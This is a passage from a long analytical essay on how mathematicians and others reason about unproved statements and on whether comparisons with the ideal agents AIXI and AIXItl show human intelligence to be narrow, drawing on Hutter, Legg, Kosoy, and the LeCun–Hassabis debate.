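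None of this measures calibration, because it covers only one question and nobody knows the answer. *Guess Which Way?* suggests that mathematicians correctly guessed many results, such as that four colours are enough for any map, before anyone proved them. To measure their calibration, we would also need the wrong guesses, which are easier to forget, and how sure people were of every guess.

### Evidence short of proof

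Mathematicians need to guess whether unproved statements are true to do their work. As Gowers explains, someone trying to prove that P implies Q often looks for a statement R such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates, and trying to prove a false one can waste months.

In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya described patterns of reasoning that people use for this. One of them applies when a conjecture A implies some consequence B, and B turns out to be true. If B was very improbable in itself, A becomes much more credible. If B was quite probable anyway, A becomes only slightly more credible. Gowers shows that both cases follow from Bayes' rule:

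probability of A, given B = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A))

Suppose A implies B, and A starts at 50%. If B had only a 5% chance of being true if A were false, confirming B raises A to 95%. If that chance was 90%, confirming B raises A only to 53%.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is unproven, but computers have verified it up to 4 × 10^18. Each verified case is only weak evidence, because there are so many primes that a number such as 10,000,000 would almost certainly be a sum of two of them even if the conjecture failed somewhere else. Gowers finds a different kind of evidence more convincing. Mathematicians can treat the primes as if they were chosen at random, subject to simple constraints such as being odd. This random model very accurately predicts how many ways there are to write each even number as a sum of two primes. The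 predictions could easily have been wrong, so their accuracy strongly supports the model, and if the model is right, Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true.

Bayes' rule doesn't supply the initial probabilities. Gowers thinks they are judgements about whether a reason exists. If the digits of pi contained no 7s after some point, for example, there would have to be an explanation, and it is hard to imagine one. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) discusses this idea as the no-coincidence principle, under which an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

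This works only for natural statements. If a quantity stayed close to 2^k up to a very large k, a mathematician would often expect that to continue. If it stayed close to (2 + cos(π log2 k)/10)^k instead, Gowers would not expect the same, because he invented that formula to be artificial. He suggests that statements are more natural when they need fewer arbitrary constants. This resembles the preference for short descriptions in the Weighting reading, but he proposes it as a rough guide, not a measure in bits.

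Experts who use this kind of reasoning can still disagree. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, would imply that the primes are spread about as evenly as the random model predicts. Gowers, who isn't a specialist in the area, gives it at least a 90% chance. Andrew Odlyzko examined 175 million consecutive zeros far beyond the usual range and found none that violated the hypothesis. Enrico Bombieri cites this as evidence for it, but Gowers describes Odlyzko as completely agnostic. Odlyzko's reason is that the function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even these zeros may be unrepresentative.

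### Predicting the number of twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (2019) describes the claim that there are infinitely many as unproved but strongly believed. The random model predicts how many pairs there should be below any limit, and Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, compares its predictions with the true counts. For a limit of one million, the calculation goes as follows:

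1. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, the chance that both are prime would be 1/(ln n)^2. Adding this up over all n to a million (using an integral) gives about 6,247 pairs.
2. But n and n + 2 aren't independent. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, while n and n + 2 are both odd half the time. This doubles the estimate.
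3. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with a chance of 4/9. For n and n + 2 the chance is only 1/3, because n has to leave a remainder of 2. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4.
4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7, and factors ever closer to 1 for larger primes. All the factors together come to about 1.3203.

The prediction is therefore 6,247 × 1.3203, or about 8,248 pairs. The true number is 8,169, so the prediction is about 1% too high. Below 10^15, where there are more than a trillion pairs, the error is less than one part in a million.

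Without the corrections, the model can be badly wrong. *Are There Infinitely Many Primes?* (2007) points out that the uncorrected model treats p and p + 1 as if both could be prime, although one of them is always even when p is above 2. The model would predict about 6,247 pairs of consecutive numbers below a million that are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3.

So mathematicians can make precise and accurate predictions from a calculation that falls short of a proof. But their success comes from a method that took number theorists decades to develop, and untrained people don't find it easy to reason this way.

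### Conjectures that looked true

In 1919 Pólya himself proposed that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that the claim fails for some n. The smallest such n, found later, is 906,150,257.

The conjecture has no exceptions in the first 900 million cases, but it is false. Odd numbers of factors keep their lead over even numbers for a very long time and then lose it. To someone who had checked only those cases, Pólya's pattern would seem to make the conjecture nearly certain. If odd and even came up like heads and tails, the chance of even never taking the lead in that many tosses would be about one in 38,000. But this reasoning assumes that the lead must behave like coin tosses if the conjecture is false, and so it overlooks the possibility of a long-lasting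 advantage that eventually runs out.

The number e^(π√163) can mislead us in the same way. Its first twelve decimal places are all 9s, so it looks like a whole number, but the thirteenth is a 2.

and the pattern ends there.

Experts can also believe two things that can't both be true. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that no stretch of k consecutive numbers further along contains more primes than the first k numbers do. By 1974 others had verified this for k up to 500. A second conjecture in the same paper generalises the twin prime conjecture. It says that any pattern of gaps between primes recurs forever unless divisibility rules it out. Caldwell recounts that Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved in 1972 that at least one of the two is false. If the second conjecture is true, some stretch of 48,098 numbers contains 4,954 primes, more than the first 48,098 numbers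 do. Nobody found the conflict for almost fifty years, and most mathematicians now doubt the first conjecture.

### Quick estimates

Ordinary people do much worse on calculations they don't have time to finish. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman reported giving high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median estimate was 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

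The proposed explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards, but not by enough. The product of the first four numbers is 1,680 in descending order but only 24 in ascending order. As in the number game, the order of the information affected people's conclusions when it should not have.

Something similar happened when people estimated how many committees one could form from ten people. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The answer is 45 for both, because choosing a committee of eight is the same as choosing which two people to leave out.

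People gave a single number in these tasks, so the results don't show how sure they were. A student who answered 512 might have known it was a wild guess. The results also don't show whether more thought helps, although most of the students could presumably have found the exact product with a pencil and a minute or two.

In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose between bets whose chances they could in principle have calculated. One bet was to draw a red marble from a bag that was half red, which wins 50% of the time. Most people preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, which wins only 48% of the time. But most preferred the 50% bet to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. Each choice lowered their chance of winning by only two percentage points, but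 both errors fit the idea that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little.

### Confidence in arithmetic

*Knowing Right From Wrong In Mental Arithmetic Judgments* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2014) came closer to measuring calibration. Every year from Grade 5 to Grade 8, children quickly judged whether each of 56 equations, such as 27 + 323 = 350, was right or wrong. They then said whether they were "positively sure", "kind of sure" or "not sure". The 190 children in the study judged 80% of the equations correctly in Grade 5 and 85% in Grade 8, but only 60% and 64% of the hard ones.

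A correct answer scored 2 points for "positively sure", 1 for "kind of sure" and 0 for "not sure", and a wrong answer scored 0, 1 and 2 respectively. These scores don't measure calibration in the usual sense. A child who is right 80% of the time averages 1.6 points by always choosing "positively sure" but only 1 by always choosing "kind of sure", although "kind of sure" seems a better description of 80%. The ratings also have no numerical meaning, so we can't compare them with the share of correct answers.

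Children with higher scores in Grade 5 improved more at arithmetic by Grade 8, even after the researchers adjusted for the children's initial accuracy. This is evidence that knowing when you are wrong is linked to learning over several years. It doesn't show whether children's beliefs about a particular equation improve as they think about it.

In *Attending to what's important*, people rated their confidence in their answers to fraction problems on a finer scale, from 0 to 100. People with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.68 in two studies. These correlations can't show whether people were well calibrated, because they would be the same if everyone's confidence were 20 points too high.

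### Does a feeling of insight help?

People sometimes think of an answer suddenly and feel that it is right before they have checked it. Most research on whether to trust this feeling uses word puzzles. In one common kind, people look for a word that goes with three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* compared answers that people said had come by insight with those they had worked out step by step.

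| Puzzle | Correct when people reported insight | Correct when people reported analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compound remote associates (the kind described above) | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

The feeling therefore helps people choose between answers, but someone who trusted it completely would often be wrong. On TriBond, most answers that came by insight were incorrect. *What about False Insights?* found that wrong answers can also bring an "Aha!" experience, though usually a weaker one.

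Solutions that come with a feeling of insight might be more accurate for reasons other than the feeling itself. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* describes a proposal that insights arrive complete or not at all, while people working step by step may guess when they run out of time. Those guesses would lower the accuracy of analysis without making insight especially reliable. The type of problem may matter too. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) contrast the finding that insights are more often correct with earlier work by Metcalfe, in which people often gave plausible but wrong answers while feeling very close to a solution.

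These word-puzzle results are weak evidence about mathematical intuition. Mathematicians also have sudden ideas, but a false lemma can feel right to them for months, whereas people can check the answer to a word puzzle in seconds.

### A missing experiment

None of these studies measured how well calibrated people are on a large set of unsettled mathematical statements. Rinne and Mazzocco came closest, but they used simple sums and three verbal ratings. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

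*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a similar test of a language model. The model estimated the probability that it could resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, and then attempted them. Its estimates were very poorly calibrated. They averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine conjectures, or about 10%. Their average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have scored. The model did have some ability to rank the problems, since a randomly chosen conjecture that it resolved had about a 71% chance of having received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that it didn't. The study measured forecasts of success, which are different from beliefs about whether the conjectures are true.

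A study could ask people to judge several hundred statements that a computer can settle but a person can't settle quickly, such as the claim that a given seven-digit number is prime. Mathematicians could also judge lemmas from unpublished papers, some altered to make them false. Participants would give a probability for each statement after ten seconds and again after ten minutes. The first answers would measure calibration, and comparing them with the second would show whether thinking improves people's estimates before they find a proof.

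The study would need many statements. If someone assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 statements, the number that turn out to be true will typically vary by about five either way through luck alone. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to distinguish a person who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time, but not from one who is right 65% of the time.

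## Does the existence of a better ideal agent make human intelligence narrow?

The critic who called human intelligence narrow relied on a theorem about an ideal agent and didn't name any task at which people fail. The argument came out over several comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. A computable agent called AIXItl is at least as good at general problem solving as any agent within certain limits on program length and computing time.
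2. The brain is within those limits.
3. So the brain is either AIXItl's equal or worse.
4. It is very unlikely to be AIXItl's equal.
5. Any agent that is worse than AIXItl at general problem solving is a narrow intelligence.
6. So human intelligence is narrow.

The critic never stated steps 2 and 5, and both are doubtful. Step 1 is true only in a weaker form than the critic needed.

### How AIXI chooses actions

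Solomonoff induction only makes predictions. In 2000, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extended it to an agent that acts. In each cycle the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its goal is to collect as much total reward as possible up to some future cycle. AIXI chooses each action in four steps:

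1. Keep every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the actions so far. Each program stands for a possible environment.
2. Give shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff induction.
3. For every plan of action, average the future reward over these environments, using the weights.
4. Take the first action of the best plan.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, and the agent has one more button to press. Under the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. Under the second, which is 12 bits long, the right button gives a reward of 5 and the left gives nothing. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the expected reward is 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 1/5 × 5 = 1 for the right. AIXI presses the right button, although the left one is four times as likely to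 give a reward.

With more cycles left, AIXI also has to consider what it would learn from an action. Hutter's later restatement of the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives an example with two options, each with a fixed penalty that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries the first option and finds that its penalty is 2. If it looked only one step ahead, it would choose that option forever, because the other's penalty is 2.5 on average. But over ten more rounds, trying the other option once and then keeping the better one gives an average total penalty of 18.25, against 20 for never trying it.

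### What the theorem says

AIXI uses all programs, as Solomonoff induction does, so no computer can run it. AIXItl is a computable version that uses only programs of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps per cycle. These programs are strategies that output actions, and AIXItl takes the best of those actions.

To find the best suggestion, AIXItl would ideally compare the expected rewards of the strategies, but those expectations are uncomputable too. Hutter's solution is to have each program output a rating along with its action. The rating is an estimate of the expected reward from following that program. AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that their ratings are never too high:

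1. Go through every string of P bits and keep those that encode a valid proof that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs for t steps each. Any program that hasn't answered by then gets a rating of zero.
4. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest rating, observe the result, and repeat step 3.

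The theorem compares AIXItl with any program that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most P bits that it never overrates itself. In every cycle, whatever has happened so far, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that program's. AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle, after a set-up period on the order of P × 2^P steps. (The later version of the theorem gives P² × 2^P for the set-up.)

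So the theorem compares ratings, which can be much lower than the rewards they estimate. Suppose one program suggests a move with an expected reward of 0.9 but can guarantee only 0.2, while another suggests a move worth 0.5 and guarantees 0.4. AIXItl takes the second move, although the first is better. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their outputs with high ratings. He adds that AIXItl may switch programs partway through a task, and that taking over another program's strategy can be as hard as finishing someone else's chess game.

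### How large is the slow-down?

Kosoy replied that AIXItl is smarter than the brain only in a "ridiculous sense", because matching a brain would slow it down by a factor of 2^n, where n is the length of a program that emulates a brain. The critic answered that the factor was large but not 2^n, and gave no other figure.

Kosoy was right. The theorem covers a program that emulates a brain only if l is at least the program's length, and AIXItl then takes about 2^l times as long per cycle as the program does.

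The human genome gives a rough idea of the program's size. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 6.2 billion bits. The full program might be longer, because a genome can't produce a brain without a cell and a womb, but much of the genome has little to do with the brain. If l is 6.2 billion, the slow-down is a number with about 1.9 billion digits. If only 1% of the genome matters, it still has about 19 million digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

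Kosoy's figure also leaves out the set-up period. According to Hutter, the proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. If the proofs were only 10% longer, the set-up would take longer than a single cycle by a factor with more than 180 million digits. The critic suggested that a clever choice of programming language could fix the problem of the additive constant. A language designed around the brain would make the program shorter, but someone would already need to know how the brain works to design it.

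The slow-down matters for step 1 because AIXItl takes more time than the agents it is compared with are allowed. Hutter writes that the best imaginable result would be an agent that runs within t steps and matches every other agent that does, but that such an agent may not exist.

A fairer comparison would give AIXItl only as much computation as a brain. By the earlier estimate, a brain could get through all 43-bit programs in about ten seconds. An AIXItl with this much computation, even with its set-up already finished, would have a guarantee only against programs about as long as five characters of text, and nobody would expect programs that short to hold a conversation or cross a road.

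The critic was right that AIXItl is a short program, and the estimate of a few hundred lines of C code may well be realistic. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of the limits l, t and P, but it takes too long to run.

AIXI uses data better than people do. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes separating data use from computing time as one of the theory's key insights. For example, AIXI could easily learn to decrypt messages from the public key alone, because its definition ignores the time needed to factor the key. This makes AIXI a poor standard for brains, which often have enough information but too little time.

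### Does a brain meet the theorem's conditions?

Step 2 requires, first, that a computer could emulate a brain. Hutter assumes that a powerful enough computer could behave intelligently, and he rejects the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that the brain relies on physics no computer can reproduce. Suppose he is right.

The brain would also have to rate its actions, and someone would have to prove that the ratings are never too high. People have some sense of how well a plan will go, but they are sometimes overconfident, and one overconfident judgement in any possible situation violates the condition. So if the ratings are people's own expectations, human brains almost certainly don't qualify.

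We could instead give the emulated brain a rating of zero, which is always safe and has a short proof. The brain would then meet the theorem's conditions, but we could conclude only that AIXItl's rating is at least zero, not which agent would earn more reward. For a useful comparison, we would need a high rating for the brain's actions and a proof that this rating is safe. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated agent could act well without any process of justification, but he concedes that its justification might not translate into a rating in a reasonable time.

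A defender of step 1 could switch from AIXItl to AIXI, which needs no ratings or proofs. No agent, including a brain, has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all the environments in AIXI's mixture. Hutter also expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as its limits grow. But no agent does better than AIXI on this average because AIXI chooses its actions to maximise it, so step 1 would then depend on whether the average is a good measure of general problem solving.

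### Agents that start with knowledge

One commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* called AIXItl brute-force search and said that Hutter's result is close to a tautology, because it assumes an agent that knows nothing about its problem and learns nothing from failed attempts. An agent that already knew the second law of thermodynamics, for example, would do better than AIXItl on questions about efficiency and competition for resources.

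This objection misdescribes the theorem. Hutter's prior gives simple environments more weight, so it doesn't treat all possibilities as equally likely, and AIXItl learns from experience. Some of the programs it runs have built-in knowledge. If a program that contains the laws of thermodynamics is short and fast enough, and provably never overestimates its own performance, the theorem applies to it too.

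The commenter was still right that a knowledgeable agent can do better in the real world. AIXItl rates programs using the Solomonoff-style prior and its own history, so facts about Earth built into a program raise its rating only as far as the prior and the evidence so far support them. Before AIXItl has evidence about cliffs, it has little reason to follow a program that avoids them.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains how this fits with AIXI's optimality. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent can earn more reward in one environment without earning less in another. But an agent that starts out knowing a lot about Earth can outperform AIXI there. Nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car run by AIXI, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

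*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes a similar point about robots. A robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and then it earns no more reward, so it can't learn from the mistake. Such a robot can't start from scratch. Animals survive through reflexes, innate behaviour, internal rewards and, in some species, years of protection by their parents.

Defenders of AIXI can reply that it could start with knowledge too. Someone could give it an encyclopaedia in its first cycles, and the limit on its prediction errors would then depend only on what the encyclopaedia left out. That would make the comparison fairer, since evolution has given people a head start. Hutter also claims less for AIXI than the critic does. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he writes that it would probably learn any learnable task better than any other *unbiased* agent. Brains are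 biased towards the world they evolved in, so his claim doesn't cover them.

### Measuring intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the average over environments into a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describe it as a variant of the ranking of agents in the theory of AIXI, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) develops it at greater length. An agent's score is

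the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^-K(environment) × the agent's expected total reward there

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the total reward in each environment lies between 0 and 1. On this measure, success in a simple environment adds more to the score than success in a complex one.

The table compares two agents in three environments, using invented lengths. The first agent only presses the left button. The second does fairly well in all three environments.

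| Environment | Length | Weight | Left-button agent's reward | All-round agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Switching between buttons pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Finding the way out of a maze pays | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total score | | | 0.125 | 0.110 |

The left-button agent wins, although it succeeds in only one environment. With a different universal machine, on which the maze takes 3 bits and the left button takes 10, the left-button agent's score falls to about 0.001, while the all-round agent still scores 0.110.

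Jan Leike and Hutter proved that rankings can change in this way in general. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI's intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if we measure it using a different universal machine from the one AIXI was built on. Any computable way of acting can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine, including always pressing the left button or behaving as any person whom a computer could emulate would. Leike and Hutter conclude that this undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI.

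The choice of machine can also make AIXI itself behave badly. Suppose the machine's shortest programs describe a world in which reward stops forever once the agent does anything but sit still. AIXI's prior gives this world 99% probability and an ordinary world 1%. Sitting still earns 0.1 per cycle in both worlds, and acting earns 1 per cycle in the ordinary world. The expected reward for acting is only 0.01 per cycle, so AIXI sits still. The two worlds look the same to an agent that never moves, so it never discovers its mistake.

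A bad prior does less harm to Solomonoff induction than to AIXI, because the next observation arrives whatever Solomonoff induction predicts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the universal Turing machine used to define the prior adds only a constant number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence, but that no similar result can hold for AIXI.

Those who think AIXI is smarter than people can still use the same machine to build AIXI and to measure intelligence. AIXI then gets the top score, but only because the score measures exactly what AIXI maximises. They would need some other reason to treat that score as a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's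 razor as a motivation for the definition. Someone could accept Occam's razor for choosing between hypotheses and still reasonably doubt that success in a simple environment shows more intelligence than success in a complex one.

### Worse than the ideal, or narrow?

Even if AIXItl were better than any human at general problem solving, we would still need step 5 to conclude that human intelligence is narrow, and step 5 rests on a confusion between how well an agent performs and how many kinds of task it can do.

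A decathlete is a more general athlete than a sprinter, even though a specialist might win each event and an imaginary athlete who held all ten world records would certainly beat the decathlete. In the table, the all-round agent earns at least half the available reward in all three environments. The left-button agent does so in only one, yet it has the higher Legg-Hutter score. We therefore couldn't use the Legg-Hutter measure to judge how broad an agent's abilities are, even if everyone agreed on a machine.

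Step 5 would also make every agent anyone could build count as narrow. Any AIXItl falls short of AIXI, and raising the limits l, t and P gives another AIXItl that is at least as good and often better. If every agent short of the ideal is narrow, the word "narrow" no longer distinguishes a person from a chess program.

In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter objected that even if AIXItl is smarter, the human mind may still be able to solve general problems. The critic replied, "I never said the human mind is incapable of solving general problems", and repeated that the mind must either equal AIXItl or be narrow. Elsewhere in the thread, the critic wrote that the "general" in AGI means more general than a chess-playing robot but less so than AIXI. By that definition people have general intelligence, so the critic's conclusion depends on using "narrow" in an unusual way.

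A better argument that human intelligence is narrow would leave out the ideal agent and show that people can do only a small share of the tasks that matter, however well they do them.

### General or universal?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, defended a view like this in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximately such systems.

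*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) answers Hassabis and Elon Musk, who had made the same objection. It follows Legg and Hutter in defining universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and interprets Hassabis's "general intelligence" as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. The paper argues that this ability is irrelevant because people have limited time, memory and attention. Even if brains could in principle compute anything, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The paper adds that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

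Hassabis's argument relies too much on what is possible in principle. Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program, but so can a programmable calculator with unlimited memory, and nobody thinks the calculator is generally intelligent. Carrying out a rule is much easier than discovering it. The claim that people can *learn* anything computable is stronger, but this strict form of the Range reading is false of every computable learner.

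But if solving only a tiny fraction of possible problems makes humans narrow, it makes far more capable agents narrow too. For example, objects with 20 yes-or-no features come in 2^20 kinds, or about a million, so the number of possible yes-or-no rules for classifying them is 2 to the power of about a million. An agent that could learn every rule with a description of up to 1,000,000 bits could still learn fewer than one in 2^48,000 of them. By this standard, an AIXItl limited to programs of that length is also narrow. Almost all the rules it misses are patternless lists of answers that any agent would have to memorise case by case, so failing to find a pattern in them is not a sign of narrowness.

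Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports a more modest point from LeCun's critics. People can be generalists, especially compared with a calculator, without being the best at every task or good at tasks they can't imagine. This distinction is missing from step 5. The article adds that LeCun's broader, practical aim is for AI laboratories to concentrate on specific, useful abilities. They could have good reasons to do that even if human intelligence is general.

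The strongest evidence for LeCun's view would be patterns that are simple and quick to compute but that people can't find. The sequence of remainders that begins 17, 20, 29 is probably an example, but a few examples don't make human intelligence narrow. To measure how narrow it is, researchers could draw short, fast programs at random, without selecting ones that seem learnable, and count how many of the patterns they produce people can find.

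## Do pattern-finding and logical uncertainty make an intelligence general?

People can fall far short of an ideal agent and still have general intelligence. In the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Kosoy attributed this generality to pattern-finding and reasoning about logical uncertainty. She wrote that narrow programs lack both abilities and that "this is why they're narrow".

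Comparing such programs with people shows only that the two abilities and breadth occur together. The abilities explain breadth only if they are sufficient for it, or at least necessary.

Pattern-finding and logical uncertainty aren't enough to make an intelligence general. A logical inductor has both, but it takes no actions and is far too slow to be useful. A general intelligence also has to be fast enough and use its beliefs to choose actions.

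Small versions of both abilities exist in narrow programs. Context tree weighting, a compression method from 1995, averages over every source in which the next bit depends on a limited number of preceding bits. It halves a source's weight for each extra bit in the source's description, so it is Solomonoff's scheme with a tiny description language. A chess program scores positions that it can't search to the end of the game. The rules of chess already determine whether White can force a win, so the score is in effect an estimate of a logical fact that the program hasn't computed.

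Kosoy could answer that people do these things for patterns and claims of almost any kind. But that makes breadth part of the definition of the abilities, so saying that people are general because they find patterns in many domains explains very little. She needs a mechanism that would produce the breadth, such as one way of learning that works for primes, shapes and other people's motives.

Whether the abilities are necessary depends partly on how one defines general intelligence. Kosoy roughly defined it as the ability to efficiently solve the average problem, weighting problems as in the Solomonoff prior. By that definition, an agent almost has to be good at finding short patterns, because problems with short descriptions have much of the weight. A commenter objected that the average includes encrypted streams that nobody can predict. Kosoy compared these streams to exam questions that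 are too hard for everyone, which don't affect the ranking because every candidate scores zero on them.

It is harder to show that logical uncertainty is necessary for general intelligence. The same commenter listed things that wolves can do and the programs of 2015 could not, such as recognising objects in a forest, controlling their limbs precisely, making plans under uncertainty and punishing cheats in a group. Wolves have this considerable range of abilities, yet there is no sign that they weigh how likely unproved statements are to be true.

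The commenter proposed instead that people can do more than other animals because the human brain contains a general-purpose computer. This computer would be slow, noisy and short of memory, but it could follow steps the brain did not evolve to perform. Reasoning about uncertain claims would then be one use of this computer, not the source of human generality.

### Two modules and a stroke of luck

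Kosoy then proposed that human intelligence has two parts and suggested how they evolved. The hard module, H, contains most of the complexity, and no search with realistic resources would find it. The easy module, E, is simple enough for natural selection to improve. In this account, an early version of E first worked with a crude substitute for H, something like a rule of thumb for a fairly narrow domain. Then, by extraordinary luck, H appeared in a chimp-like ancestor and replaced the substitute, and selection quickly adapted E to H.

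She didn't say whether pattern-finding or logical uncertainty belongs to H or to E, so it is hard to know what a neuroscientist should look for. Her evidence came from timing. If a very improbable step happens within some period, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in it, so it would be suspicious if H had appeared soon after the last thing it depended on.

Kosoy's best candidate for a recent prerequisite was hands, which she dated to about 100 million years ago. She estimated that Earth would have trees for another 600 million years. A step equally likely to come at any time in those 700 million years would fall within the first 100 million about one time in seven. The timing therefore doesn't rule out her hypothesis, but it doesn't support it.

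Commenters pointed to dolphins, octopuses and some birds, which seem fairly intelligent though they are not closely related to people. If intelligence of that kind evolved several times, it can't have required extraordinary luck. Any hard step would then have to lie between such animals and people. Kosoy said she was more confident that a hard step existed than that it lay between chimps and humans.

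Another commenter noted that a few tens of thousands of genes reliably build a thinking brain in every generation. A description of H must therefore be short enough to fit in the genome. But searching through all programs of even a few thousand bits is infeasible, so H could fit in the genome and still be impossible to find by trial and error.

### Could anyone design a general intelligence?

The hypothesis depends on Kosoy's conjecture that the work of finding the most intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. If she is right, engineers could not design a general intelligence from scratch. They would have to copy H from the human brain and could improve only E.

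Several commenters replied that hard problems often have good approximate solutions. For example, nobody can guarantee finding the shortest route through every set of several hundred cities in a reasonable time, but delivery companies use methods that find acceptable routes. Kosoy answered that limits from complexity theory apply to rules of thumb as well as to exact methods. This is correct, and for some problems even a rough approximation is probably intractable, but she had not shown that designing an intelligence is one of those problems.

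One commenter suggested a trick, which is to write a short program that searches for an intelligent program and then runs it. The short program is easy to find because the search only begins when it runs. Kosoy replied that her measure of intelligence limits computing time, so a program that spends billions of years searching would score badly.

The commenter who mentioned wolves argued that the hypothesis predicts the wrong order of progress. If getting from worm to chimp was easy and from chimp to human was hard, machines should have matched chimps before humans. By 2015 they could beat people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could not do what a wolf does in a forest. Kosoy answered that such programs succeed only at very narrow tasks and fail at creative ones such as proving theorems.

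Machines have since proved theorems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, a study run in August 2026, the model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved nine open conjectures in geometric analysis. Engineers built it without extracting a module from a brain. They train such models by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, the kind of design process Kosoy expected to fail.

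Her one remaining good reply is that training on human text may be a way of copying H without examining a brain. In 2015 she wrote that there was no practical way to invent the brain's methods "without copying the answer from the actual brain". Language models learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, which records the results of human thinking. A system that became equally broad without any human data would refute this reply. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go without human games, but it played only board games.

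### An agent that studies its own calculations

Kosoy later built a research programme on the mathematics of agents around both abilities. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she starts from AIXI and lists what is wrong with it, including its need for unlimited computation. Her 2015 definition concerned average performance over many possible worlds, but people live in only one, and a good average doesn't ensure success there. So she now wants a proof that an agent will learn to do well in every environment of some large class.

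She takes human history as a hint that such a guarantee exists. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, but they turned out to be reasonably good at writing code and designing rockets.

No agent can have this guarantee for all environments. Suppose pressing the left button brings permanent ruin in one world and permanent success in another, while the right button does the opposite. Whichever button the agent presses first, it fails permanently in one of the two worlds. Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps.

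Even without traps, acting is harder than predicting. In Kosoy's example, an agent earns a reward only after it enters a secret password. If the password has 30 random bits, its description is short, but the agent needs about half a billion attempts on average to find it. A Solomonoff inductor that watched someone type the same password repeatedly would make only a few dozen mistakes predicting it. So an agent's losses, unlike a predictor's errors, can't always stay in proportion to the complexity of its environment.

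She proposes handling logical uncertainty with a "metacognitive" agent, which can run any program and observe the output as well as act on the world. It learns about calculations from experience, just as it learns about the world. Suppose it must choose among a thousand bridge designs, and a full simulation of each takes a day. It could simulate twenty, notice that a one-second check of the main beam usually predicts the result, and use the check on the rest. It would then have reasonable degrees of belief about the results of the 980 full simulations it never ran.

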